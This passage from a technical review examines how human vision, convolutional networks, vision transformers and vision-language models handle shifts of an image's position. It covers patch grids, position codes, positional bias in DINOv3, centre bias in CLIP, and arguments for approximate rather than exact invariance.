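The decline in the first four rows could come from the change of position or from eyesight, which is sharpest at the centre, so that a shape 9 degrees away is harder to see wherever one learned it. The last two rows compare places equally far from the centre, and they still show a drop of eight points when the position changes. A similar comparison in another of the experiments also showed a drop of eight points (93% to 85%), while a third showed only two (83% to 81%). With ten people in each experiment, the true drop could easily be anywhere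 from two to eight points.

The same problem is central to a dispute over an experiment with Korean letters. In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) showed people who could not read Korean a letter for 33 milliseconds, then a second letter about two seconds later, and asked whether the two letters were the same. When the first letter was at the centre of view, accuracy stayed high for letters 2 degrees tall even with the second letter 7 degrees away, but for letters half a degree tall it dropped at a distance of only 1 degree. Han and colleagues concluded that human tolerance to shifts is limited and depends on size.

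Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, object that Han and colleagues' baseline had both letters at the centre, where people see best. They used Han and colleagues' supplementary data to compare letters shown twice in the same off-centre place with letters shown on opposite sides, up to 14 degrees apart. Accuracy was about the same. Han and colleagues had rejected poor eyesight as an explanation because Korean readers scored above 85% even at the furthest positions used for comparison. Blything and colleagues reply that Korean readers have years of practice with blurred letters at the edge of their vision. That is plausible, and comparing places at the same distance from the centre is the better test anyway.

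Human vision is very tolerant of shifts but not exactly invariant, and much of its shortfall comes from the eye. A classifier doesn't have this limitation, because a photograph has about as many pixels per object in the corner as in the middle. Blything and colleagues tested an ImageNet-pretrained VGG16 without global average pooling on the same 24 shapes, and it came close to human results. Its accuracy fell from about 100% to 85% over shifts of four times a shape's width. Requiring exact invariance to large shifts would therefore hold networks to a stricter standard than people meet. But networks do worse than people on one-pixel shifts, which can change a network's label even though people can't see them.

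A network that matches human accuracy may still process images differently. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (2021) reports that invariance to changes in how an object appears increases from lower to higher areas of the human visual system, but decreases from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. *SEIS* (2026) finds that invariance increases with depth in the networks it examines, so the trend probably depends on which networks are tested and how invariance is measured.

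### The argument from scale

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn invariance from more data, so engineers need not build it in. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that a trained vision transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet18, a convolutional network, even though the transformer has far less built-in structure for handling them. In Djolonga and colleagues' tests, training on more photographs made accuracy more even across the frame. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. AlphaFold 3 dropped the built-in equivariance of its predecessor and relies on augmentation instead.

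Their own experiments show that a network can learn something like a rule. They trained small transformers to classify 3D shapes given as lists of points, with a few shifted copies of each shape, and then tested them on larger shifts than any in training. Much of the invariance carried over, although invariance to shifts was harder to extend than invariance to rotations or changes of size. Inside the networks, the attention of all the points often settled on one landmark point, and the next step tended to counteract the original coordinates, as subtracting the landmark's position would. For example, in one dimension, subtracting the landmark 2 from the points 2, 5 and 9 gives 0, 3 and 7. If the points shift by 10, to 12, 15 and 19, the landmark becomes 12, and subtracting it gives 0, 3 and 7 again.

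The problem is harder for photographs than for lists of points. A list of points has no border or pixel grid, and nothing leaves the frame when the shape moves, so the shift is an exact symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues say that augmentation is not a uniform substitute for built-in equivariance, and that images remain to be tested.

Other recent work marks out where learning falls short:

- *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compares an equivariant network with one trained on augmented data. In the range where the equivariant network succeeds, the augmented one never reaches the target accuracy. The comparison favours the equivariant network somewhat, because its pooling layer in effect averages over all the transformed versions of a test input, while the other network sees one.
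- *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that networks without the symmetry built in do worse when training shows only some of an object's transformed versions. The letter Z in its corner is an extreme case.
- *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) is more favourable to learning. It shows that augmentation together with regularisation, an extra pressure on the weights during training, can draw a network towards equivariance.

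*SEIS* reports that augmentation with shifts, rotations and similar changes doubled the invariance score in the deepest part of one network's encoder, but only from about 0.09 to 0.18.

The argument from scale has a weakness for photographs, because a billion more pictures by people who centre their subjects would add little information about small subjects in corners. DINOv2 also remained sensitive to one-pixel shifts despite its large number of training images.

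Learned invariance can also be lost through further training. Biscione and Bowers's networks lost part of theirs after more training at a single position. The result proved for idealised convolutional networks, by contrast, holds for any weights, so later training cannot undo it. Adapting a pretrained classifier to a fixed camera, with the subject always in the same place, closely resembles Biscione and Bowers's experiment, so the classifier is worth testing again if the camera is later moved.

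## Position in vision transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer applies the same weights to every part of an image, as a convolutional network does, but it has no sliding filter and usually needs no padding. Position instead affects its output through the grid that divides the image into patches, the encoding that marks where each patch lies, and the step that combines the patches into one representation.

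### From patches to one vector

A common design cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels high. With three color values per pixel, each patch holds 768 numbers. The network uses the same learned weights for all 196 patches to turn each patch's numbers into a new list of numbers, called a vector. It also adds a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

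An operation called attention then lets the vectors exchange information. From each vector the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The update for vector i is a weighted average of all the values,

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and the weights for each i add up to 1. A typical model does this in 12 successive blocks, each of which also applies a small network to every vector separately. Many models then read the label from the class token alone, while others average the patches.

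This calculation does not depend on where a patch lies. If the patches were reordered, attention would give the same vectors in the new order, and the class token would not change. The model would therefore be invariant to cyclic shifts by whole patches, but it could not distinguish a face from the same face with its patches rearranged. Designers prevent this with a position code. The simplest kind is a learned vector for each place in the grid, which the model adds to that patch's vector before the first block.

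In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to learned position codes inside four trained models. They split each network's activity into 3,840 simpler features and found that about 20 of them responded to particular bands of rows or columns. In the three models that could classify, exchanging these features between patches of the same image lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than exchanging them with the same patch of another image, which lowered it by at most 0.7 points. So these models depend heavily on information about how the patches fit together. The experiment doesn't show whether they give more weight to one part of the frame, because scrambling the features destroys the arrangement everywhere.

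### One pixel across a patch boundary

As Michaeli and Soudry point out, cutting an image into patches and taking weighted sums of their pixels is the same as a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. A stride of 16 is much coarser than the strides of two in most convolutional networks, and it comes in the first layer.

A row of eight pixels, split into two patches of four, shows the effect. A weighted sum with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 reduces each patch to a single number. The position code adds −3 to the first patch's number and −6 to the second's, and ReLU then sets any negative result to zero. The subject is two adjacent pixels with values 2 and 1 on a black background. A slash marks the patch boundary.

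| Shift to the right | Pixels | Patch values | Sum | With code and ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 2 1 / 0 0 0 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 7, 0 | 7 |
| 1 pixel | 0 0 0 2 / 1 0 0 0 | 8, 1 | 9 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| 2 pixels | 0 0 0 0 / 2 1 0 0 | 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 2 1 | 0, 10 | 10 | 0, 4 | 4 |

Shifting the subject by one pixel splits it between two patches and changes both values. After a shift of four pixels, the second patch contains exactly what the first one did, so the plain sum returns to 10. The position code breaks even this symmetry, because it makes the same content produce different values in the two patches.

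Shifting a real photograph sideways by one pixel brings in very little new content, but every patch loses one of its 16 columns and gains another, so all 196 patch vectors can change at once. Only 196 of the image's 50,176 cyclic shifts, or one in 256, move it by whole patches. Michaeli and Soudry stress that a position code based on the distance between patches can restore equivariance only for those 196 shifts. The other shifts change the contents of the patches, which no position code can undo. This may partly explain why Shifman and Weiss found one-pixel failures in OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

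### Positional bias in DINOv3

DINOv3 is a vision transformer that Meta trained on over a billion images without labels. Other programs find matching things in different images by comparing the vectors DINOv3 produces for each image patch. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) found that these matches depend partly on position. A patch on the left of one image tends to resemble patches on the left of another, whatever the images show. The false matches appear mainly in areas with little content, such as a plain background.

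This is surprising because DINOv3 uses a rotary code, which is supposed to express only the offset between patches. A rotary code adds nothing to the patch. It treats pairs of numbers in the queries and keys as arrows on a plane and rotates them by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. Suppose a query in column m and a key in column n start with an angle φ between them. After the rotation their product is

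‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(φ + (m − n)θ),

where θ is the rotation per column. Moving both patches three columns to the right changes nothing, since m − n stays the same.

However, the class token has no position in the grid, so the model does not rotate it. The dot product of its key with a patch's query contains cos(φ + mθ), which depends on the patch's column, m. The grid is also finite, so a patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left.

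A plain wall cut into five patches shows how the border can leak in. Let each patch attend equally to itself, its immediate neighbours and the class token, and give the patches the value 0 and the class token a constant value of 1. An inner patch averages four values and gets 1/4, while an end patch averages only three and gets 1/3:

| Stage | Five patches of a plain wall |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 0 |
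| After one layer | 0.33 0.25 0.25 0.25 0.33 |
| After two layers | 0.53 0.46 0.44 0.46 0.53 |

The border made the end patches different from the others, and that difference then spread inwards, much as the effect of zero padding does in a convolutional network. Without the class token, this wall's patches would have stayed identical, because an average of equal values doesn't depend on how many there are.

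Mannes and colleagues found this border effect in four models with rotary codes. They shuffled the patch contents so that the image would not indicate position, then trained a linear classifier to read each patch's row and column after four blocks. The classifier was right 95–100% of the time for patches at the border but only 14–56% for those in the middle, compared with 7% for guessing. When they stopped the patches from attending to the class token and similar extra vectors, accuracy at the border was still 72–91%. With real image content, the classifier can therefore locate border patches even without the class token, though the extra vectors help, most of all in DINOv3.

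Rotary codes also supply position again in every block. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six blocks, the last six restored 50–71% of the spatial structure. But when they removed position from a model with learned codes, it did not return.

### The code or the training

The leak explains how a rotary model can encode a patch's position, but not why DINOv3 encodes it so strongly. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) compared models by using a linear formula to predict each patch's coordinates from its vector. It used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position.

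| Model | Position code | Trained with labels or captions? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Rotary | No | 0.97 |
| DINOv2, small | Learned | No | 0.86 |
| Masked autoencoder | Learned | No | 0.79 |
| Segment Anything | Learned | With object outlines, after training without | 0.77 |
| CLIP | Learned | Yes | 0.12 |
| EVA02 | Rotary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Standard ImageNet transformer | Learned | Yes | 0.07 |

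Models with rotary codes appear near both ends of the table, so the code alone cannot explain how much positional bias a model has. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that training without labels causes the bias, but say they cannot yet explain the effect. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, fits this explanation less well, and they suggest that a task with an answer for every pixel may also preserve position. Cuttano and colleagues attribute DINOv3's bias to Gram anchoring, a training step that keeps the similarities between patches stable. That might explain why the bias is weaker in DINOv2, but the masked autoencoder has plenty of positional bias without Gram anchoring.

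Results from Mannes and colleagues also make the division by training less clear, since some models trained on labels evidently do keep position. They tested three transformers with learned codes, all trained on ImageNet labels. In the last block, a linear classifier could still identify which of 196 places a patch held 8%, 35% or 91% of the time, depending on the model. They shuffled the patches and used a different measure, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Pawlowsky and colleagues' scores.

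### Removing the bias

Cuttano and colleagues remove the bias from DINOv3 without retraining it:

1. Pass an image of random noise through the model. It has no meaningful content, so the main patterns in its patch vectors reflect position.
2. Find the few directions in which these vectors vary most, and collect them as the columns of a matrix B.
3. Replace every patch vector f of a real image by f − BBᵀf, which deletes its component along those directions.

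If the only positional direction were (1, 0), for example, the correction would change a patch's vector from (5, 2) to (0, 2). The correction raised the share of correct matches by up to 6.6 percentage points on the task of finding corresponding points in two images. It is applied only when comparing different images. Grouping patches within one image uses the original vectors, because there it helps to know which patches are close together.

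Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the position code with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to the distance between them. They measured distance as if opposite edges of the image touched, so no patch is closer to a border than any other. In a small test, a single attention layer learned to turn fixed random input into a map of coordinates with a learned or rotary code, but not with ALiBi. They then trained versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with ALiBi to reproduce the original models' vectors. On microscope images, the scores fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3, where a negative score means worse than guessing the average. On photographs of textures, the ALiBi versions still scored 0.26 and 0.17.

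The new DINOv2 version was about as good as the original at labelling the regions of ordinary photographs, and both new versions marked the parts of battery materials more evenly. But on a 1,500-by-1,500 image, the memory needed rose from 240 to 765 megabytes. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a picture of a dog, the new DINOv2 followed local colour and texture more and no longer grouped the dog's head as one thing. They also note that position can be useful, for instance in images of layered materials.

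In *AutoRASOR*, Zhang, Taha and colleagues (2026) use a simpler workaround in a system that runs an electron microscope automatically. They take DINOv3's vectors from its fifth layer, where they found little positional bias, instead of its last. Pawlowsky and colleagues also saw DINOv3's individual features become more positional with depth. But Mannes and colleagues found strong spatial structure in a larger DINOv3 after only four blocks, so anyone copying the workaround should check the layer on their own images.

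### How CLIP loses subjects near the edge

CLIP and EVA02 have little positional bias in the table above, but models from both families recognise central subjects much better than off-centre ones. Their patches can carry almost no positional information while the step that gathers them still favours the centre.

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* tests 17 CLIP-type models, which classify an image by comparing its vector with those of candidate captions. The real-photo test uses 418 pictures of an object on, beside or under a chair, armchair or table. The 105 "on" pictures count as central and the other 313 as off-centre. Each model must choose between the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer) and an unrelated answer. All 17 did worse on the off-centre pictures. The last two columns show off-centre accuracy after the two repairs described below.

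| Model | Centre | Off-centre | Off-centre, red boxes | Off-centre, attention changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 21.8% | 49.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 56.5% | 48.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 23.3% | 25.2% |
| EVA02-L, 336 pixels | 89.5% | 33.5% | 73.5% | – |

These figures overstate the effect of position. The test asks for two objects, so a model fails if it answers "a chair" to a picture of a pot beside a chair, even though the chair is there. OpenCLIP's 10.5% is well below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests that the model is biased toward one of the wrong answers. Moving the pot from the seat to the floor also changes how the two objects relate and which one dominates the picture.

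A synthetic test isolates position better by placing one small picture, such as an animal, a garment or a dish, on a textured background, either in the central cell of a seven-by-seven grid or in the outer ring. Averaged over the four OpenAI and OpenCLIP models above, accuracy for the smallest pictures was 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% in the ring, a relative loss of about a seventh, compared with nearly half on the real photographs. Some centre bias therefore remains when only position varies, but competition between two objects probably causes most of the larger gap on the photographs.

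The study expresses an image's final vector as a weighted list of words to see what information is lost. "Dog" had a weight of 0.034 when a dog was in the centre of a table scene, but it was no longer among the highest-weighted concepts when the dog was at the edge. Maps of the last layer show the class token attending mostly to the middle, while the patches' own attention still covers objects near the edge. The maps are selected examples, but one of the repairs also supports the explanation that the object is lost because the class token attends too little to the edge.

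That repair sets the class token's attention to itself to zero in the last layer and scales up its attention to the patches until the weights again add up to 1. The patch vectors don't change. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, off-centre accuracy rose from 31.9% to 49.2%, so the patches must have held information that was missing from the class token. But the repair can't move attention from the centre to the edge. If the class token's attention weights are 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for a central patch and 0.1 for an edge patch, the patch weights become 0.8 and 0.2, which is still a ratio of four to one. This may explain why accuracy on the grid test rose slightly everywhere while the gap stayed at 3.4 points.

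The other repair uses a separate detector to find objects and draws red boxes around them. It raised off-centre accuracy by 40 points for EVA02-L but lowered it by 10 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. On the grid test, it reduced average off-centre accuracy from 22.1% to 19.8%. Averaging the patches instead of using the class token does not work in an already trained model either, because CLIP's last layer was trained only on the class token.

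### A transformer built to follow shifts

Michaeli and Soudry's Alias-Free ViT changes all three places where position enters. It starts from XCiT, a transformer that already contains some convolutional layers. The model turns the image into patches through several smaller subsampling steps, with a blur before each, and has no position code. Removing the position code from the smallest XCiT raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%, presumably because the convolutional layers already encode how neighbouring patches fit together.

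The main change concerns attention. Ordinary attention calculates a weight for every pair of patches, and its exponential function causes trouble with fine detail, as ReLU does. XCiT instead compares channels, meaning the separate numbers in each patch vector, across the whole image. For channel i of the keys and channel j of the queries, the basic calculation is

Σₙ Kᵢ(n) Qⱼ(n),

summed over all positions n. If Kᵢ is 1 2 0 and Qⱼ is 3 1 4, the sum is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. A cyclic shift turns them into 0 1 2 and 4 3 1, and the sum is 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 again. Michaeli and Soudry prove that this also holds for shifts by a fraction of a position. The network can apply any function to these sums, including an exponential, and use the results to mix the channels of the values at each position, so the output moves with the input. The class token joins only near the end and gathers the patches in the same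 way, which makes it invariant.

The table compares three versions of the larger model under cyclic shifts. The worst case is the worst of 169 shifts, in half-pixel steps up to three pixels in each direction.

| | Standard XCiT | Grid chosen by content | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole pixels | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
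| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

The alias-free model also had the highest worst-case accuracy of the six transformers tested under realistic crop shifts of up to six pixels. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, but did better than the ordinary hybrid models when the image moved by fractions of a pixel. Training the alias-free model took seven times as long as training the standard XCiT, so the method is hard to justify for models the size of DINOv3 unless faster code becomes available.

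### Questions about an image

Models that answer questions about images usually pass the patch vectors from a vision transformer to a language model. Since the language model receives many patch vectors rather than a single summary vector, CLIP's loss of position information at the class token need not affect it. But the patch vectors may also carry little information about their position. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a patch's position is easy to read from the early vision layers and hard to read from the last ones. The language model then rebuilds the position information, most clearly around layer 12 in one 7-billion-parameter model. Patches at the four corners of the image keep a strong position signal and seem to serve as landmarks.

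In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models recognise things equally well across the frame. They placed one shape at a time in each of the 81 cells of a nine-by-nine grid, using every combination of four shapes, six colours and three finishes, which gave 72 pictures per cell. LLaVA-NeXT 13B, an openly available model, named 97% of the shapes correctly overall, but only 83% in one top corner (about 12 errors) and 90% in the other. It scored 100% in almost every cell in the lower part of the grid. Rizzoli and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the last patches it receives, which come from the bottom of the image.

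The pattern depends on the question. When the same model had to say whether a surface was matt or glossy, its accuracy reached 81% near the centre but fell to 45% towards the corners, below the 50% expected from guessing. Molmo, another open model, named shapes almost perfectly everywhere except in the top right corner. So Rizzoli and colleagues' conclusion that performance depends heavily on position fits the difficult question much better than the easy one.

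### Small shifts and changed answers

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images cyclically by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels left and right and asked the same question each time. At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the 560 images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer for 17%. In the terms used for classifiers, worst-case robustness was 81% for GPT-4o and 83% for Gemini, and consistency was about 92% and 93%.

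The failures cluster in certain images. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for about a fifth of images, and in those images about four in ten shifts changed it. If every shift had an independent 8% chance of changing the answer, 49% of images would have been affected. Low confidence explains much of the clustering, since in one open model stability under visual changes correlated strongly with confidence. But a two-pixel shift changed that model's answer to whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and the probabilities moved a long way, so not every case was a near-tie. Questions about counting objects or reading text were affected about twice as often as questions about the scene as a whole.

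Some of GPT-4o's changes may have nothing to do with the shift. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that its accuracy varied slightly between identical runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. This variation can't simply be subtracted from the 19%, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in the accuracy figure. Random variation can't explain the whole effect, however, because the five open models that Rosenfeld and colleagues ran without random sampling still changed at least one answer for 11% to 24% of images.

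Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, repeated the test with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on several thousand multiple-choice questions. Cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of all answers, and 16.8% of images had at least one answer change. In one set of 27,944 shifted questions, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong ones became right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points and reflected almost none of the instability.

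Wani and colleagues also measured the model's internal representation as it produced its answer. Shifting the image moved this representation by an average of only 4% of the usual distance between unrelated images, a comparison that Shifman and Weiss's nearest-neighbour test lacked. The "hidden instability" that Wani and colleagues emphasise comes mainly from overlaying text on the image, which moved the representation by 78% of that distance.

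Larger models were not more stable. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version (65.4% compared with 61.7%), but it changed its answer at least once on 48% of images, compared with 38% for the smaller model. The figures for changed answers cover rotations, rescaling, cropping and added text as well as shifts, so they don't show how model size affects stability under shifts alone.

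All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and no published test seems to measure how shifts affect the newer models' answers. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other skills, such as *Lost in the Grid* (2026), which tested whether GPT-6.1 could name the cell that held an object on maze boards. It scored 43.3% on boards with flat colours and no grid lines, and 88.8% when row and column labels ran along the border. The model evidently detected the object but had trouble counting cells to locate it. A model could have this trouble reporting position even if its answers never changed under a shift.

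*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which copied out 167 of 170 diagrams without error. It also got 167 right after a 6% change of perspective, which moves many parts of the picture by different amounts, and 163 after a 12% change. In a second run on the unaltered diagrams, it got all 170 right. These differences are small enough to be chance. However, clean diagrams are easier than cluttered photographs, and the totals don't show how the model would respond to a shift of a few pixels.

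## The case for approximate invariance over exact invariance

Most image classifiers ignore position only roughly, and it isn't obvious that engineers should want exact invariance. The case for approximate invariance, where a shift may change the output by a small bounded amount, rests on four claims. Labels change when a shift is large enough, position can help identify a subject, a model should be about as asymmetric as its data, and exact invariance can take a lot of resources to achieve. Each claim can hold without the others, and some support partial invariance instead, where the output stays fixed under some shifts but not others.

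### Labels change under large shifts

A chain of one-pixel crop shifts can lead from any photograph to any other, so a classifier that is exactly invariant to such shifts on every image gives every photograph the same label. ImageNet's test set is spread evenly over 1,000 categories, so this classifier would be wrong on 99.9% of it.

The obvious reply is to ask for invariance only while the whole subject stays in the frame.

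That target also fails when a scene has two subjects. Suppose a dog and a cat, each 60 pixels wide, stand 40 pixels apart in front of a wall, and the frame is 224 pixels wide. One crop shows the dog alone, with the cat just outside the frame, and its label is "dog". Moving the crop 60 pixels towards the cat brings the whole cat into view without losing any of the dog, so the label must still be "dog". But shifting a crop of the cat alone towards the dog can produce the same image without losing any of the cat, so the label must also be "cat". A classifier that outputs a single label can't meet both requirements, but one that outputs a separate yes or no for each category can, because both animals are in the frame.

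Exact invariance is a reasonable target for a classifier's yes-or-no answers while the subject is in view, but a poor one for the probabilities behind them. As the crop moves, new background comes into view, and some of it is evidence about what the subject is. If a bowl of cat food appears beside a half-hidden animal, the probability of "cat" should rise a little.

I think this is the best argument for a tolerance, as opposed to a restricted set of shifts.

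However, this argument justifies a change in the classifier's answer only when the new content explains it, not when the subject has merely moved from an even column to an odd one.

### Position as evidence

An exactly invariant model cannot use the subject's position, even where it would help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give a way to calculate the loss. They take a model that treats an image x and its transformed copy g·x alike, and distinguish three cases:

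| Type of symmetry | Condition | Example with shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | g·x occurs in the data and has the matching label | A dog moves slightly to the left |
| Incorrect | g·x occurs in the data but has a different label | The dog leaves the frame and only lawn remains |
| Extrinsic | g·x never occurs in the data | A cyclic shift puts the dog's head at one edge and its tail at the other |

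A single model can have all three types on the same dataset, for different images and different shifts.

Making a model invariant to transformations that can change the correct label sets a minimum on its error. An orbit is the set of images that the transformations turn into one another. An invariant model gives every image in an orbit the same label, so the best it can do is choose the most common correct label and get the other images wrong. Suppose the task is to label plain blue patches as sky or sea, and 60% come from the top of a photograph and are sky, while 40% come from the bottom and are sea. A model that uses position can label every patch correctly, but one that is invariant to position gets at least 40% wrong.

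Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on printed digits with a network that has built-in invariance to quarter-turns and reflections. Its accuracy was 63.1% on 6s and 76.2% on 9s, compared with 94.9% and 96.1% for an ordinary convolutional network. If a 6 turned upside down were identical to a 9, the invariant network could not have exceeded 90% overall. It reached 92.5%, probably because the two shapes differ slightly in some fonts.

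Extrinsic symmetry, where the transformed images never turn up in the data, can remove an easy cue. In one simulation, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey. A network with built-in mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found cases where extrinsic symmetry helps, and nobody has a general rule for predicting whether it will help or hurt. This matters for photographs because most large cyclic shifts produce pictures that no camera would take.

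Whether position is useful evidence depends on the dataset. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, study what they call distributional symmetry breaking, where an image and its transformed copy are not equally likely to occur. Their test for it needs no knowledge of how the dataset was made:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Apply a randomly chosen transformation to each item in one half.
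3. Train a small network to tell the two halves apart, and measure its accuracy on new items.

If the data are symmetric, no network can do better than 50% accuracy. If every item has one preferred orientation out of r, the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/(2r), because one in r of the transformed items ends up in its original orientation. For quarter-turns that is 87.5%, and the test network reached 86.9% on handwritten digits. For rotations in three dimensions, it scored 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of everyday objects, and 98.3% on QM9, which contains 133,000 small molecules.

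A preferred orientation may not help predict the answer, though. On ModelNet40, training with random rotations lowered accuracy on the ordinary test objects from 78.1% to 62.0%. On QM7b, a smaller set of molecules with a test score of 89.7%, the same kind of training nearly halved the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, which describes how its charge is spread. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a second measure, a ratio comparing how well orientation alone predicts the answer before and after random rotation. A ratio of 1 means that orientation doesn't help. The ratio was 1.41 for ModelNet40 and 1.03 for the dipole moments.

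The same distinction applies to centre bias. Photographers put both dogs and cats in the middle of the frame, so the bias by itself is little help in identifying the animal. An asymmetry in the data is a reason for a position-dependent model only if it differs between categories.

Lawrence and colleagues tested rotations and the order of atoms, not shifts of photographs. Repeating the test with cyclic shifts could mislead, because most of these shifts leave a visible seam. A network could score close to 100% by finding the seam, without learning anything about framing. Moving the crop window within a larger scene would avoid this.

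Their theory adds a less obvious way that forced invariance can do harm. They analyse linear regression where the right answer depends only on d₀ invariant features out of d. With more examples N than features, full augmentation always helps, reducing the expected error from σ²d/(N − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(N − d₀ − 1), where σ² is the noise variance in the answers. For N = 1,000, d = 500 and d₀ = 100, the error falls from about 1.00σ² to 0.11σ². With more features than examples, augmentation can hurt even though the right answer is perfectly invariant. This happens when some features that vary with the transformation correlate strongly with the invariant ones. These features provide a second measurement of the same thing, and augmentation makes it unusable.

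However, positional evidence is only as reliable as the framing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues assume that the test data come from the same source as the training data, and the ModelNet40 results show how far accuracy can fall when that assumption fails. The network trained without rotations was 16 points better on objects in their usual orientation. But when the test objects were rotated at random, its accuracy fell to 16.9%, while a network trained with rotations scored 62.4%. Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with red and green blocks showed the same danger with position. Where position is informative, as with a fixed security camera, engineers can keep the recogniser invariant and supply the position to a separate step, which they can remove when the camera moves.

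### Matching the asymmetry of the data

A natural rule is that a model should be as asymmetric as the function it has to learn, but no more. In their 2022 paper on fluids, Wang and colleagues prove that a strictly equivariant model must somewhere be wrong by at least half the true function's equivariance error, which supports only the first half of the rule.

They also prove a result in the other direction, which the triangle inequality gives in a slightly sharper form. If a model's output is everywhere within c of the right output, its equivariance error differs from the right function's by at most 2c. For example, if the right function has an equivariance error of 0.10 and the model is always within 0.02 of it, the model's equivariance error lies between 0.06 and 0.14. Any sufficiently accurate model therefore obeys the rule, even if nobody designed it to, which makes the rule less useful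 than it sounds. The rule can guide design only if building in the right amount of symmetry helps a model become accurate, especially when data are scarce.

Petrache and Trivedi split a model's error in two. The approximation error is the error of the best function the model could represent. The generalisation error is the gap between the model's performance on the training examples and on new ones. Building in more symmetry leaves fewer functions to choose from, which lowers the generalisation error but can raise the approximation error.

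Let λ be the share of all transformations that change the loss by at most ε, for every function the model can represent, and let N be the number of training examples. For a finite group and a large enough Nλ, the part of their bound that depends on symmetry is

2ε + (Cλ^(1/d) − ε)₊² + C₁/√(Nλ).

Here d is the dimension of the group, which is two for shifts of an image, and the subscript + means that a negative value counts as zero. The constant C grows with the rate at which the right output can change as the image changes. The squared term bounds the approximation error. The last term shows the benefit of symmetry, since multiplying λ by four has the same effect on it as using four times as many examples. Adding examples does not reduce 2ε, the penalty for a loose symmetry.

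With ε = 0 and d = 2, the bound becomes C²λ + C₁/√(Nλ), which is lowest at

λ* = (C₁ / (2C²√N))^(2/3).

Petrache and Trivedi draw an illustrative curve with C = C₁ = 0.04 and a million examples. For shifts, those values give λ* = 0.054, where this part of the bound is 0.00026, compared with 0.0016 under full symmetry. The constants are arbitrary, so only the shape of the curve means anything. Eight times as many examples would halve λ*, because data can take the place of built-in symmetry. (The paper's appendix leaves out the square when it derives the optimum, so its formula makes λ* fall faster.)

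Their example of a convolutional network near the image border shows what λ means for photographs. The network labels every pixel. For an image n pixels wide and a filter k pixels wide, their wrapped grid has width n + k − 1, so that

λ = (number of shifts in the ε-stabiliser) / (n + k − 1)².

For n = 224 and k = 3, the grid has 51,076 shifts. Some possible choices are:

| Shifts under which the output should follow the input | Number | λ |
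|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 pixels either way, in both directions | 361 | 0.7% |
| All that keep a centred subject of 100 by 100 pixels in view | 15,625 | 31% |
| The most that the example allows, n² | 50,176 | 98% |

Petrache and Trivedi point out that circular padding or wider zero padding changes only the network's symmetry, and that the data's symmetry still fails near the border, so large shifts worsen the mismatch with either kind of padding. The scheme also covers a stride of two, which on an infinite grid leaves exact symmetry only for even shifts, giving λ = 1/4.

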